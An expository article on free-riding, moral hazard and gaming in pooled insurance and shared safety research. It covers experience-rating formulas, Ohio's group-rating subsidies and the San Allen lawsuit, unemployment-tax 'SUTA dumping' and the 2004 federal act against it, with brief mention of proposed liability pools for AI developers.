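# Free-riding and gaming in pooled liability insurance and shared safety testing

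## How pooling works and why members are tempted to exploit it

Members of a pool jointly pay losses that any one of them causes or suffers. Employers pool the cost of workplace injuries, owners of nuclear reactors pool the cost of a possible accident, shipowners pool claims for collisions and oil spills, and banks pay into common funds that protect depositors. In recent years legal scholars have proposed pools for companies that build the most capable AI models. A pool gives victims a solvent payer and keeps a single accident from ruining a firm. It also gives each member a reason to let others pay, to hide its own record, or to arrange its affairs to pay less under the pricing rules.

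### Why firms pool

Insurance exists, according to NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, because an insurer can forecast the losses of a large group fairly well but cannot forecast which member will suffer them. (NCCI, the National Council on Compensation Insurance, is a US body that collects claims data for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work.) Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing 500 million dollars of damage. A firm on its own owes nothing in most years, but a single accident may bankrupt it. If the 100 firms split every loss equally, each pays 5 million per accident, and the group expects one accident a year. The chance of four or more in a year, which would cost each firm at least 20 million, is slightly under 2%.

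This arithmetic assumes that the firms' accidents are independent. Firms that depend on the same component can all have accidents on the same day, and the pool then owes payment on all their claims at once. An undated memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which disrupted about 8.5 million Microsoft devices.

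Firms also pool because no insurer will cover them. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers entering a new market usually start with small policies and wait for claims data. They cannot do this when a risk is both new and catastrophic, so they tend to leave the market. The owners of the first nuclear power plants could not find an insurer, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases governments had to push insurers back in. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, expects insurers to treat catastrophic AI risks the same way, by refusing cover, filling policies with exclusions, or charging premiums above 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit.

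The remaining reason concerns the victims. A firm or person is judgment-proof when they can't pay the full damages they might cause, so the part they can't pay doesn't deter them. A teenager with 300 dollars in the bank who rides an uninsured scooter into a pedestrian is judgment-proof for nearly the whole hospital bill. Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the accident is large enough. If a company has assets of 100 million dollars and a 1% yearly chance of causing a billion dollars of harm, the public's expected loss is 10 million a year, but the company's is only 1 million, because it can lose no more than it has. A precaution that costs 2 million a year and removes the danger entirely is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the company.

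A premium that follows the risk would fix this, since the company would pay for the expected harm each year instead of escaping it through bankruptcy. But the company would not want to pay 10 million a year to insure against a danger that costs it 1 million, so Trout argues that governments must make such cover compulsory. Trout also cites the economist T. Randolph Beard, who points out that some of the money a nearly insolvent firm spends on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims. The firm therefore bears only part of the cost of safety and may even overspend on it. This effect weakens as accidents become rarer, so it does little to reduce the problem for catastrophes. Studies of environmental damage find a strong judgment-proof effect, and one of them, on drilling companies, finds that requiring insurance can help.

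Pools take several legal forms. A mutual is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. A captive is an insurer owned by one firm (a pure captive) or a few firms (a group captive) to cover their own risks. A pure captive does not pool risk, because the owner's money pays the owner's losses. The insurance requirement that Trout recommends for AI developers would rule out pure captives. Firms can also pool risk by contract or by statute, without an insurer of their own.

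### Moral hazard, adverse selection, free-riding and gaming

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full cover on a hire car might park it in spaces he would avoid with his own. In a pool of five firms that split all losses equally, a member bears only a fifth of the damage it causes. Insurers try to limit moral hazard with a retention, the part of a loss that a member pays itself before the pool pays, and with inspections, safety conditions and refusals to pay careless claimants. Trout finds wide agreement among scholars that mutuals do this better than insurers with outside shareholders, because their members know the trade, watch one another and keep the savings. Part of the case for mutuals is that they account for nearly all the prominent successes of insurers as safety regulators. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how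 many mutuals failed at the same job.

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to join, and better risks to leave, when all pay the same price. If an employer offers optional dental cover at one price, staff who need crowns are more likely to sign up than staff with perfect teeth. In a pool of ten firms, five might have expected losses of 50 each and the other five 150 each. At a common price of 100, the pool breaks even. If a rival offers the five safer firms cover at 60, they leave, and the price for the remaining five has to rise to 150. Insurers can start this process as easily as members can. NCCI warns that if every employer in a trade paid the trade's average, insurers could seek out the employers that cost less to insure and avoid the costly ones. The memo on AI insurance imagines two AI developers in one price band, one with rigorous testing and staged releases and the other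 without. The careful developer pays part of the cost of insuring the careless one.

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit, such as insurance cover, reputation or research, while contributing less than one's share. A firm can free-ride without making an insurance claim. Customers who cannot judge one company's product often judge the whole industry, so a company that skimps on precautions still benefits from the reputation that its competitors' precautions have earned.

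Gaming is lowering one's price or raising one's rating under a scheme's rules without lowering the risk. For example, parents might register a teenager's car in the mother's name so that the insurer charges for an experienced driver. Unlike moral hazard, gaming may not make the member's conduct any more dangerous, but someone still has to pay for it, and in a pool that is the other members. *Individual Risk Rating* (Sherwood 2001), a chapter in the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook, describes a workers' compensation pool for fire districts in one US state. The pool set its total charge for 1998–99 at $1,109,000 and then divided it among a fixed list of members, so other districts had to pay each dollar that one district saved.

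Sherwood's requirements for a good pricing system include resistance to manipulation. For example, a member that sets its own case reserves (estimates of what open claims will finally cost) can cut its price by being optimistic if the price depends on them. The chapter also describes a scheme that is harder to game, from an insurance group for roller-skating rinks. A rink earned a 10% discount for floor supervision only if it had one supervisor for every 200 skaters at all times, its supervisors wore a distinctive uniform and were at least 18, and it had a written training programme and a record of the training. It got no partial credit, and the insurer could check compliance by audit or surprise inspection. Discounts based on vaguer criteria encourage what the memo on AI insurance describes as controls that are easy to display but have less to do with the actual hazard.

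### Pricing a member by its own losses

An insurer that wants to keep low-risk members and reward care cannot charge everyone the average premium. The most common remedy is experience rating, which bases a member's premium on its own past losses. Finger calls this merit rating in *Merit Rating for Doctor Professional Liability Insurance*. NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020) reports that 740,000 American employers qualified for experience rating in workers' compensation insurance in 2019, and that NCCI calculated 1.2 million price adjustments in a year.

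The insurer begins with the class rate, the average price for firms in the same line of work, and multiplies it by a modifier:

modifier = 1 + Z × (actual losses − expected losses) / expected losses

Expected losses are what an average firm of that size and trade would have had over the same period. Z, the credibility, is the weight from 0 to 1 that the formula gives to the member's own record rather than the class average. If a firm has expected losses of 100, actual losses of 40 and a Z of 0.5, its losses are 60% below expectation. Half of that is 30%, so the modifier is 0.7 and the firm pays 70% of the class rate. Had its losses been 160, it would have paid 1.3 times the class rate. With Z at 0 it would pay the class rate whatever its losses, and with Z at 1 its price relative to the class rate would depend only on its own record. An example in Sherwood, for a general liability policy,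 has expected losses of 138,883 dollars, actual losses of 172,547 dollars and a Z of 0.44, which gives a modifier of 1.107.

Small firms get a low Z because their records are mostly luck. If a small workshop has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year and a more dangerous one has a 10% chance, the safer workshop will get through three years without an accident 86% of the time and the more dangerous one 73% of the time, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. If both firms were a hundred times larger, the safer one would average about 15 accidents over three years and the other about 30, a difference that chance would seldom hide. Luck can also make a small firm's record look too bad. NCCI gives the example of a small employer that has no claims for years and then one injury that costs many times its premium. An insurer that based the premium on that record alone would charge enough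 to put the employer out of business.

A study note for actuaries, *Fundamentals of Individual Risk Rating, Part I* (1992), sets out the usual way to express this. In its simplest form Z = E / (E + K), where E is the firm's expected losses and K is a constant that the designers of the plan choose. With K at 100 the results are:

| Expected losses | Z | Modifier with no losses at all | Rise in the modifier from one loss of 50 |
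|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The smallest firm can never save more than 9%, however careful it is, but a loss five times its expected total raises its price by 45% instead of 500%. Sherwood describes the choice as a balance between sharing risk and bearing it. A low Z protects a small member from bad luck but leaves most of the cost of its carelessness with the class, so the moral hazard remains. Credibility can also depend on the expected number of claims, which matters for pools that cover disasters. If no member has ever had the accident the pool covers, even a very large firm's record contains almost nothing to rate, and the pool has to judge members by inspection, much as the skating insurer did.

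Real schemes refine the formula. Whether an accident happened indicates more about an employer than how much it cost, which may depend on whether the victim had children. NCCI therefore splits each claim at a threshold ($18,000 in most states, according to the edition of its guide that covers 2021) and gives more weight to the part below it. An employer with ten $5,000 injuries gets a much higher modifier than one with a single $50,000 injury. California's rating bureau, WCIRB, used to give the upper part of a claim a weight that rose with the employer's size, from zero for very small employers to 78% for the largest. Since 2017 it has ignored the upper part.

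The modifiers help predict losses. Evans (2015), writing in the actuarial journal *Variance*, describes how NCCI staff reviewed the plan by sorting employers into five equal groups by modifier and comparing their later losses with their premiums. At class rates, the groups with high modifiers had higher losses relative to their premiums. Once premiums were adjusted by the modifiers, the differences mostly disappeared. The test also showed that the modifiers had begun to understate the differences between good and bad employers, because the threshold had stayed at 5,000 dollars while the average claim more than doubled. NCCI responded by raising the threshold to 15,000 dollars plus inflation over three years. The plan also counts only 30% of any claim for medical bills alone, because employers had an incentive to pay such bills themselves without reporting them.

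### Paying before the loss and paying after it

The schemes described so far mostly charge prospective premiums, which the insurer sets from past losses and collects before anything goes wrong. But these premiums are slow to reflect changes in members' conduct. A modifier that takes effect in January 2021 typically draws on policies that began in January of 2017, 2018 and 2019, so an accident in 2020 does not raise the employer's premium until 2022.

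Prospective pricing lets brokers select firms for past luck. Of 1,000 identical firms, each with a 10% chance of an accident every year, about 729 will have clean records after three years. A broker can gather those 729 into a group and obtain a discount for it, but they are no safer than the other firms. The group should have about 73 accidents the following year, the same rate as the firms left out. If Z is too high for firms of that size, the discount is larger than the group's future losses justify, and the rest of the pool has to fund it. Ohio's state fund for workers' compensation had this problem on a large scale.

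With retrospective premiums, the insurer adjusts or collects the premium afterwards, based on actual losses. In an NCCI plan that Sherwood explains, the employer pays a deposit at the start. The insurer recalculates the premium from the claims 18 months after the policy began, then at 30 and 42 months, and so on until both sides agree to stop. Because losses during the policy period set the price, past luck no longer helps a firm, and a firm that improves its safety benefits sooner. The premium is also less stable, so these plans often cap it and spread the cost of losses above the cap over everyone in the plan.

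Retrospective premiums encourage default after a loss. Claims tend to grow as they age, so the first recalculation will probably produce a refund, and later ones will take back most or all of it, or more. For a few years the employer holds money that it is likely to owe. If it closes, goes bankrupt or moves to another insurer and disputes the bill, someone else must cover the debt. The risk of default is greater in a pool that charges its members only after a disaster, because a large levy may come in a bad year for the whole industry, and a member that expects one has a reason to leave first. An equal levy also gives members little incentive to be careful, because the member that caused the accident pays no more than the rest.

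### Sharing research and tests without selling insurance

Members of a consortium that shares safety research or testing face the same temptation to let others pay as members of an insurance pool. Suppose a set of safety tests costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five companies. The tests are worth 20 to the group, but no company will build them alone, because it would pay 10 for a benefit of 4. If all five contribute 2, each comes out ahead by 2. A company that contributes nothing while the other four pay 2.5 each comes out ahead by 4. Each company therefore has a reason not to contribute, and if enough of them hold back, the tests won't be built.

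Trout suspects that AI developers underinvest in safety research because its costs come early and do not shrink with use, while its results, mostly ideas and algorithms, spread easily to rivals. The argument rests on economists' findings about other intangible assets, and Trout does not measure how much safety work AI developers actually lose to imitation. Insurers can sometimes do the research instead. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers can agree on such a venture far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. By the same reasoning, requiring AI developers to join a mutual would commit them to a joint research venture, though Trout doubts that an insurer would pay for speculative methods with no bearing on its members' current products.

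A research consortium lacks some of an insurer's tools. It has no claims record from which to calculate a modifier, and contributions are hard to compare because one company sends money, another sends staff, and a third sends test results that took little effort to produce and reveal very little. Withholding safety results from members that contribute too little is the obvious sanction but an awkward one, because an accident at the excluded company may damage the reputation of the whole industry, including the companies that shut it out.

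## Ohio's group rating plan: discounts for hand-picked employers

Ohio employers that do not insure themselves buy workers' compensation cover from a state fund, and the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation sets the premiums. The Ohio Court of Appeals explained in *San Allen, Inc. v. Buehrer* (2014) that the bureau estimates the cost of the year's claims and expenses, allows for a reasonable surplus, and divides the total among employers. A discount for one employer therefore raises the price for others. From 1991 the bureau gave groups of mostly small employers discounts of up to 90%, and it let private organisations choose the members.

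Each class of occupation has a base rate, the price before any adjustment for an employer's own record. The bureau multiplies the base rates by an off-balance factor to make up for the discounts it grants. If discounts would cut the fund's income from 100 to 80, a factor of 1.25 restores it. Ohio would have needed such a factor even without groups, because individual employers with good records also got discounts, but the groups made the factor much larger.

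### From the statute to the plan

The 1989 law that created group rating came out of negotiations between employers' associations and unions. Preston Garvin, a lobbyist for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce who took part, testified that the law was meant to get small employers "in the game" by giving them a reason to care about their claims. They had little reason to care because the rating formula gives a small firm's record hardly any weight. The law let similar employers combine their records, and the bureau would rate them as one firm. Supporters expected members to keep careless employers out or press them to improve.

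The statute required the bureau to treat a group as a single employer "for purposes of retrospective rating". The bureau copied the sentence into its regulations but replaced "retrospective" with "group". The plan it opened on 1 July 1991 was prospective, so the discount depended on members' claims in earlier years rather than in the year of cover. Garvin did not remember anyone discussing retrospective rating in the negotiations and was surprised to learn later that the word was in the law.

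Combining records raised the members' credibility. Under the simple credibility formula with K at 100, an employer with expected losses of 10 can save no more than 9% on its own. If 60 such employers combine, their expected losses are 600 and Z rises to 0.86, so the group gets an 86% discount if no member has had a claim. With 90 employers, the discount is 90%. Ohio used its own credibility tables, but they also gave more weight to larger groups. That extra weight makes sense for a large group that stays together, because luck averages out across it, but not for a group whose members were admitted because they had no claims.

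The bureau's rules let a sponsor, such as a trade association or a chamber of commerce, choose its group's members each year. An employer's claims counted against the group only while the employer belonged to it, so a sponsor could remove a claim from the group's record by dropping that employer the next year. A large company cannot do this with a factory that has had an accident. One consultant compared the plan to a fantasy sports league in which people pick their players after the season is over. John Pedrick, the bureau's former chief actuary, testified that sponsors started with a target modifier and then put together a membership that would produce it.

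### Equal risks at different prices

Imagine 100 employers in one trade, each with true expected losses of 10 a year, so that the fund has to raise 1,000. Over the rating period 60 of them happen to have no claims. A sponsor puts those 60 into a group, which earns a modifier of 0.1, and the other 40 pay the full base rate. At a base rate of 10 the fund would collect only 60 from the group and 400 from everyone else. To raise 1,000 it needs a base rate of

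1,000 / (60 × 0.1 + 40) = 21.74

An employer in the group then pays 2.17 and an employer outside it pays 21.74 for the same risk. The group contributes about 130 towards expected losses of 600, and the 40 outsiders contribute about 870 towards expected losses of 400. Raising the base rate recovers little from the group, because members pay only ten cents more for each dollar added.

Some of the 60 employers will have claims the following year. If they stayed in the group, its record would move back towards the average and its discount would shrink. The sponsor can instead replace them with employers from outside the group whose records have stayed clean, so the group keeps its modifier of 0.1.

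In a 2007 presentation, Pedrick gave a real comparison of two carpentry firms, each with a payroll of $500,000 and no claims. The firm in a group with the maximum discount paid $4,805 a year for its cover, while the other, which was new and belonged to no group, paid $48,050.

The plan grew quickly, according to figures from the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation's *Group Rating Overview*. The last column gives the group off-balance factor, the percentage that group discounts added to base rates.

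| Year beginning 1 July | Groups | Employers in groups | Group off-balance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 94 | 5,426 | 3% |
| 1993 | 357 | 32,658 | 13% |
| 1996 | 351 | 61,061 | 25% |
| 2000 | 344 | 72,714 | 37% |
| 2007 | 595 | 98,800 | over 40% (estimate) |

Every increase in base rates made a group discount worth more to employers who did not yet have one, which presumably helped the groups grow. By 2007, about 100,000 of roughly 280,000 policyholders were in groups.

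Estimates of the subsidy from outsiders to group members vary. In October 1993 the bureau's administrator told its board that group discounts had added $222 million to other employers' premiums for that rating year. A consultant put the subsidy at about $128 million in 1994. The consultant's figure may be lower because only the undeserved part of the discounts counts as a subsidy. In 2007 Pedrick estimated the subsidy at over $200 million a year, an average of $1,251 for each employer outside the groups. The Associated Press' *Injury raises workers' comp cost*, which summarised an investigation by the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, cited an outside analyst's estimate that group members had underpaid by more than $870 million in three years.

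Actuaries proposed to limit the damage by capping credibility, Z. The discount for a group with no claims equals Z, so the cap also limits the discount. Pinnacle, one of the bureau's consulting firms, projected that an 80% cap would lower average base rates by 13% from their 2004 level, and that the 53% cap it recommended would lower them by 27%. The bureau published these projections in *Base Rate Impacts*. Another firm, Oliver Wyman, recommended a 60% cap, according to the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation.

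In the example of the 100 employers, a 53% cap on the discount gives the group a modifier of 0.47. The base rate falls by about a third, to 14.66, and a member of the group pays 6.89. The cap limits the discount, but the sponsor can still pick the lucky employers, so employers with identical risks still pay very different prices.

### What happened to employers that sponsors dropped

An employer that lost its place in a group went from paying too little to paying too much. *Accurate rates*, a bureau brochure from about 2008, lists increases between 2005 and 2006. A nursing home's premium rose from $3,221 to $29,969, a taxi service's from $5,689 to $55,111 and a hotel's from $659 to $9,398. The average increase for an employer that left group rating was $8,600.

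Aladdin's Baking Company in Cleveland told reporters that it expected to pay over $70,000 more a year after two workers filed claims for falls. An oil-drilling firm that lost its group cover after one accident stopped working in Ohio. The bureau reported that a third of the employers that lost their group discount in 2006 either cancelled their cover or filed for bankruptcy. It gave no comparable figure for other employers, and some of those that lost the discount may already have been failing.

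Employers faced these increases after a claim whether or not they had been careless. *Group Rating Stakeholder Meeting* (2007), the bureau's published minutes of a July 2007 meeting, records the lawyer Stuart Garson's complaint that sponsors dropped employers after one claim even if the employer had broken no safety rule. The bureau's committee on disputes had no power to review such decisions. The size of the increases also gave employers a strong motive to hide claims, and some members of the Dayton area's chamber of commerce paid injured workers' wages themselves instead of reporting the injury.

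For-profit companies called third-party administrators sold the discounts and usually charged a share of the savings, so they earned more when the discounts were larger. George Haenszel, a participant in the meeting, said this share had once been 30% to 40% but competition had brought it down to 1% or 2%. The law required a sponsor to have existed for at least two years and for some purpose other than group rating. Denny Davis, whose company screened employers for groups, suggested that 20 to 30 of the 75 sponsors then approved in Ohio might be no more than a telephone and a post office box.

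### Warnings from the actuaries

The bureau's advisers predicted the problem before the plan opened. The actuary Robert Finger warned in 1990 that group rating could manipulate the rating process, push up base rates and make employers outside the groups pay more than they should. A 1991 report called the potential for manipulation "considerable". The bureau commissioned seven more independent studies between 1993 and 2007. All found that outsiders were subsidising the groups and recommended changes. Deloitte Consulting reviewed the whole rating system at the legislature's request and reported in 2009 that it knew of no other state with a programme that worked so badly.

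Little changed partly because the problem did not show in the fund's overall finances. Aon Risk Consultants, in *Ohio Bureau of Workers’ Compensation Oversight Commission RFP #B07016* (2007), found that the fund collected enough in total to cover its losses, although some employers were heavily subsidizing others.

The gains were also much more concentrated than the costs. Phillip Parker, president of the Dayton area's chamber of commerce, testified that 800 of its members saved $12 million a year, an average of $15,000 each, while employers outside the groups paid an average subsidy of $1,251. A lawyer asked him whether every employer had a right to a fair premium based on its risk. Parker answered that programmes like group rating allowed the chamber to maximise discounts, and that this was why he was there. Employers outside a group could also hope to join one. Of the roughly 302,000 employers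 that later sued the bureau as a class, 89,439 had spent part of the disputed period in a group.

### San Allen v. Buehrer

Three companies sued the bureau in December 2007, and the case became a class action for private employers that had paid inflated rates outside the groups between 2001 and 2008. After a trial without a jury, the judge ruled against the bureau in December 2012. In March 2013 he ordered it to pay back $859,440,258.79.

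The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld most of this in May 2014. It found that the bureau had broken the law in two ways. First, the 1989 statute required it to rate groups retrospectively, and nothing in the statute authorised a prospective plan. The bureau argued that this requirement applied only if it chose to offer retrospective rating, but the court held that the wording was mandatory. Second, another section of the law required "fixed and equitable rules", which the court took to mean that each employer's premium should reasonably match its risk. Pedrick conceded on the stand that the rules had been fixed but not equitable.

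The opinion opens by blaming a "cabal" of bureaucrats and sponsors' lobbyists for rigging the rates. It gives strong evidence that the bureau knowingly overcharged employers outside the groups, including one bureau official's testimony that the bureau knew by 2001 at the latest that they were paying too much. The evidence for a conspiracy is weaker, and in a footnote near the end the judges suggested that legislators should have investigated whether the cause was negligence or collusion.

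To calculate the award, the plaintiffs' actuary, Allan Schwartz, replaced the off-balance factors of 2001 to 2008 with 1.23, the uniform factor that the bureau adopted in 2009 when it reformed its rates. If a class's factor had been 1.64, the corrected base rate would be 1.23 / 1.64, or 75% of the actual one, and a quarter of the premium would be an overcharge. He left out classes that contained no grouped employers and classes whose factor had been below 1.23. The bureau objected that using his formula in those years would have left it more than $2.5 billion short. The objection is fair as a point about the fund's finances, since the formula lowers the outsiders' premiums without raising anyone else's, but it does not show that the outsiders owed the money.

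The bureau's main defence was that the class as a whole had gained. Its expert, the actuary Robert Conger, compared what class members had paid with what they had received. He counted $1.87 billion in dividends and the discounts that some members had received while in groups, and concluded that the class had cost the bureau $861 million more than it paid. The court rejected this as a test of fairness because the statute referred to the individual risk, not to a class in aggregate, and because nobody had used Conger's method to judge the rating system before the lawsuit. It also observed that some policyholders in any insurance scheme will cost more than they pay, since this is what they buy insurance for.

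The appeals court did accept Conger's argument on one point. An employer that had paid too much for three years and too little for five had not obviously lost money overall, but the trial judge had compensated it for the three years alone. The appeals court ordered him to recalculate the award by subtracting the earlier discounts from the overcharges. That reduced the award to just under $651 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Workers’ Comp Agency Settles Overcharges Lawsuit* (2014), and the two sides settled for $420 million in July 2014.

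Business Insurance (2015) reported that the bureau posted 24,140 cheques worth $255 million, lawyers received more than $137 million, and about $25 million stayed in the state fund. Class members had to submit claims to receive anything, and the bureau sent only one cheque for every 12 or 13 of them. The average cheque was about $10,600.

The employers and sponsors that had profited from the discounts paid back none of the subsidies. The court said it had no means of recovering them, so the money came out of the state insurance fund, to which all policyholders contribute. The evidence did not show whether later employers would have to pay higher premiums as a result.

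### Whether grouped employers became safer

The sponsors argued that members had earned their discounts. Andrew Doehrel, president of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, told reporters that members had become more safety-conscious and reduced their claims. At the 2007 meeting, Ty Pine said that his organisation employed four or five field consultants to advise members on safety. Haenszel thought that prices did more than training, because employers who have to attend a class read the newspaper, while a steep rise in premium gets their attention. Several plaintiffs themselves testified in San Allen that the discounts had given them a strong incentive to keep a good safety record.

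The only figures the bureau produced in support were that employers in groups had claims costs 20% below the average and employers outside them had costs 30% above it. The appeals court accepted this as enough to show some rational connection between group rating and workplace safety, which was all it needed to decide that the state could constitutionally treat the two kinds of employer differently. The gap doesn't show that joining a group made anyone safer, because sponsors admitted employers that had few claims, so it would exist even if no employer changed its behaviour. The figures also suggest how far the discounts exceeded any real difference in risk. If costs in groups were 80 for every 130 outside them, a fair discount would have been about 38%.

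Other evidence is mixed. A consultant told the bureau in 2004 that group rating might have reduced the fund's losses overall, though not by enough to justify the discounts. Aon concluded in 2007 that the groups had no material effect on total losses. Aon reviewed five years of the bureau's finances, long after the plan began, so it might have missed a change in accident rates during the 1990s. According to the minutes of the 2007 meeting, specific safety requirements could improve groups' losses in a way that was "not currently being seen in the data".

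Ohio required little of groups to improve safety. Its rules said that a group had to "substantially improve accident prevention", but they did not define this or set a way to measure it. A sponsor had to submit a safety plan every year and offer eight hours of training, which no employer had to attend. Todd Spence, the bureau's director of employer consulting, estimated that 30% to 40% of sponsors met only the bare minimum, with plans that were little more than a binder on a shelf.

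The bureau's two largest direct incentives for safety, a premium discount programme and a drug-free workplace programme, were priced more accurately than group rating. Oliver Wyman evaluated both every year and found that participants' losses were about as large relative to their premiums as other employers' losses, so the discounts were justified.

A convincing test of group rating would follow the same employers before and after they joined and compare them with similar employers that stayed out. None of these figures comes from such a test. Researchers would also have to find out how many injuries members had not reported.

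### The reforms

The bureau began to lower the maximum discount in small steps in 2005. In November 2007 its board cut it from 90% to 85%, effective July 2008, although the bureau acknowledged that independent reports put the actuarially sound level at about 50% to 60%. The bureau made larger changes in 2009. It applied the uniform off-balance factor of 1.23 to every class and added a "break-even factor" for grouped employers, which reduced their discounts in practice. It also cut base rates for employers outside the groups by 25.3%, as *OH BWC Approves Plan To Ensure Premium Equity For All Employers* reported.

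The bureau lowered the group discount again in November 2009, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Bureau of Workers’ Comp Lowers Group Discount Rate* (2009). Supporters of the old plan in the Ohio General Assembly drafted a bill to suspend the break-even factor for two years from July 2010 and to forbid the bureau to lower the maximum discount below 65% during that time.

The bureau had predicted that a 53% cap would reduce Ohio's average rate from $3.00 to $2.19 per $100 of payroll. Oregon's national comparison of rates put Ohio at $3.00 in 2007 and $2.24 in 2009 (Insurance Journal, 2010). This is close to the prediction, but the caps cannot be credited with the whole drop, because the bureau's actuaries had also forecast lower claims costs. Part of the fall in base rates also saved employers as a whole nothing, because grouped employers were losing some of their discounts at the same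 time.

In November 2008, while San Allen was still before the trial court, the judge ordered the bureau to stop using the prospective plan from July 2009 and to introduce a retrospective one. The legislature then replaced the word "retrospective" in the statute with "group", effective 6 January 2009, and the judge withdrew the order. The amendment allowed the bureau to keep rating groups prospectively, but it did not address how sponsors selected employers.

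The bureau introduced a retrospective group plan in 2009 anyway. The version in force from July 2024 is set out in the Ohio Administrative Code's *Group retrospective rating program* (2024). Each member first pays the premium it would owe on its own, without any group discount, so joining a group no longer raises the credibility of its record. The bureau then adds up the claims from injuries that members' employees suffered during the policy year. It does this 12, 24 and 36 months after the year ends, and each time it calculates:

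retrospective premium = basic premium factor × standard premium + developed losses

Standard premium is the total the members paid. Developed losses are their claims so far, including reserves, increased to allow for the usual growth in claims over time. The basic premium factor covers the cost of the plan's two limits. No single claim counts for more than $500,000, and the group chooses in advance the most it may have to pay in total.

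Suppose the members paid $2 million, the factor is 0.3 and losses come to $1 million. The retrospective premium is $1.6 million, and the group gets $400,000 back. If losses were $2.2 million, the formula would give $2.8 million, but a group that had chosen a maximum of 1.25 times its standard premium would owe only $2.5 million. The bureau would bill it for another $500,000.

A sponsor gains nothing here by collecting employers with lucky records, and it cannot escape a claim by dropping the employer. After the application deadline, it can remove a member only with the bureau's approval, and only if the employer concealed a merger or the true nature of its business. The sponsor may leave an employer out of the following year's group, but that employer's claim still counts towards the year of the injury.

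The plan weakens each member's incentive to be careful. The bureau divides refunds and extra charges among members in proportion to premium, regardless of who caused the losses. If a member that pays 5% of the group's premium has an accident costing $100,000, its refund falls by about $5,000 and the other members lose the rest. But the bureau still rates each member individually, so that member's premium may rise in later years, and the group can decline to readmit it.

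The rule also includes protections against members that take early refunds and then fail to pay later charges. Employers must be up to date with their payments before they join. The bureau may hold back part of the first two refunds, subtract unpaid charges from any refund due for another year, and charge penalties for late payment. Prospective group rating is still available, but an employer may not belong to both kinds of group in the same year.

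## How employers hide or shed a bad claims record

In Ohio, sponsors kept their groups' records clean by dropping employers that had claims. An employer can also keep its own record clean without a sponsor, either by leaving a bad record behind in a company it no longer uses or by keeping claims off the record. Both are gaming, because they lower the employer's price without lowering its risk. American employers shed their records on a large scale in unemployment insurance. Much of the research on hidden claims comes from workers' compensation in Canada.

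### Moving workers to a company with a clean record

Each American state taxes employers to pay benefits to people who lose their jobs. The state charges the benefits to the former employer's account and sets the employer's tax rate from that record. Coffey, Vroman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K), SSA*, a study for the US Department of Labor, give the usual reasons for setting rates this way: it discourages layoffs, puts the cost on the employer responsible, and gives employers a reason to check that their former workers' claims are genuine. Other countries charge every employer the same rate.

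States do not recover all benefits in this way. Each state caps its tax rate, so an employer at the cap can cost the fund more than it pays. An employer that closes stops paying, even if its former workers are still drawing benefits. The state spreads these costs, which are typically 30 to 40% of benefits, over all employers, and an employer that sheds its claims record adds to them.

Officials call this SUTA dumping, after the State Unemployment Tax Act, their shorthand for the states' tax laws. Suppose a building firm employs 1,000 people, and its state taxes the first $9,000 of each person's wages. The firm lays off many workers every winter, so its rate is 7%, or $630 a worker. The owner then does the following:

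1. He forms a second company and puts ten of the workers on its payroll. The new company has no record, so the state charges it a standard rate for new employers, say 3%.
2. He keeps those ten in work for a few years. Nobody claims benefits, and the second company's rate falls to the state's minimum of 0.5%, or $45 a worker.
3. He moves 900 more workers to the second company on paper. They do the same jobs on the same sites, but the tax on their wages falls from $567,000 a year to $40,500.
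4. When winter layoffs push up the second company's rate, he moves the workers again, to a third company that he has prepared in the same way.

The owner saves $526,500 in the first year and lays off as many people as before. *Unemployment Insurance* (Cramer, 2003), testimony to Congress from the General Accounting Office, called this an affiliated shell transaction. In a purchased shell transaction, a new company buys an existing business with a low rate. For example, a new restaurant chain that expects high staff turnover might buy a small bookkeeping firm, take over its rate and put the waiters on its payroll.

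Coffey and colleagues also describe "buffering". An employer moves the workers it plans to lay off to a subsidiary and keeps them there until all the wages that determine their benefits come from the subsidiary. The employer then lays them off and closes the subsidiary, so the state has no employer to charge for their benefits.

Consultants sold these schemes openly. One of Cramer's investigators called four consulting firms, posing as the owner of a construction company with about 1,000 employees. Three were willing to help, and one of them described the method as "kind of a shell game" and said it was legal but "more of an ethical issue". Cramer's office also surveyed the state officials who run unemployment insurance. Fourteen states had identified specific cases in the previous three years, with losses of more than $120 million, and 21 states had no law aimed at the practice.

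One state later told Coffey and colleagues about chains of commonly owned companies, with names like ABC I, ABC II and ABC III, that moved their payroll from one company to the next each year and left the charges behind. In 2004 the state traced $75 million of lost revenue to 25 employer accounts, enough to raise every employer's tax rate by 0.1 percentage points, or $9 for each worker who earned over $9,000. Some of these practices were legal at the time.

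### The 2004 act and its enforcement

Congress responded with the *SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004*, which President Bush signed on 9 August 2004. It gave the states until 1 January 2006 to change their laws. If an employer transfers business to another company with substantially the same owners, managers or control, the state must transfer the unemployment record too, so the builder's second company would inherit the record that went with the 900 workers. If someone who is not yet an employer buys a business solely or primarily for its low rate, the state must refuse to pass on that rate. The states also had to look for violations and set civil and criminal penalties for people who knowingly broke these rules or advised others to break them.

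Detection was fairly easy because employers already report each worker's wages to the state. North Carolina developed software that searches these reports for groups of workers who move from one employer's account to another. Of the 53 unemployment programmes (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands), 44 adopted it.

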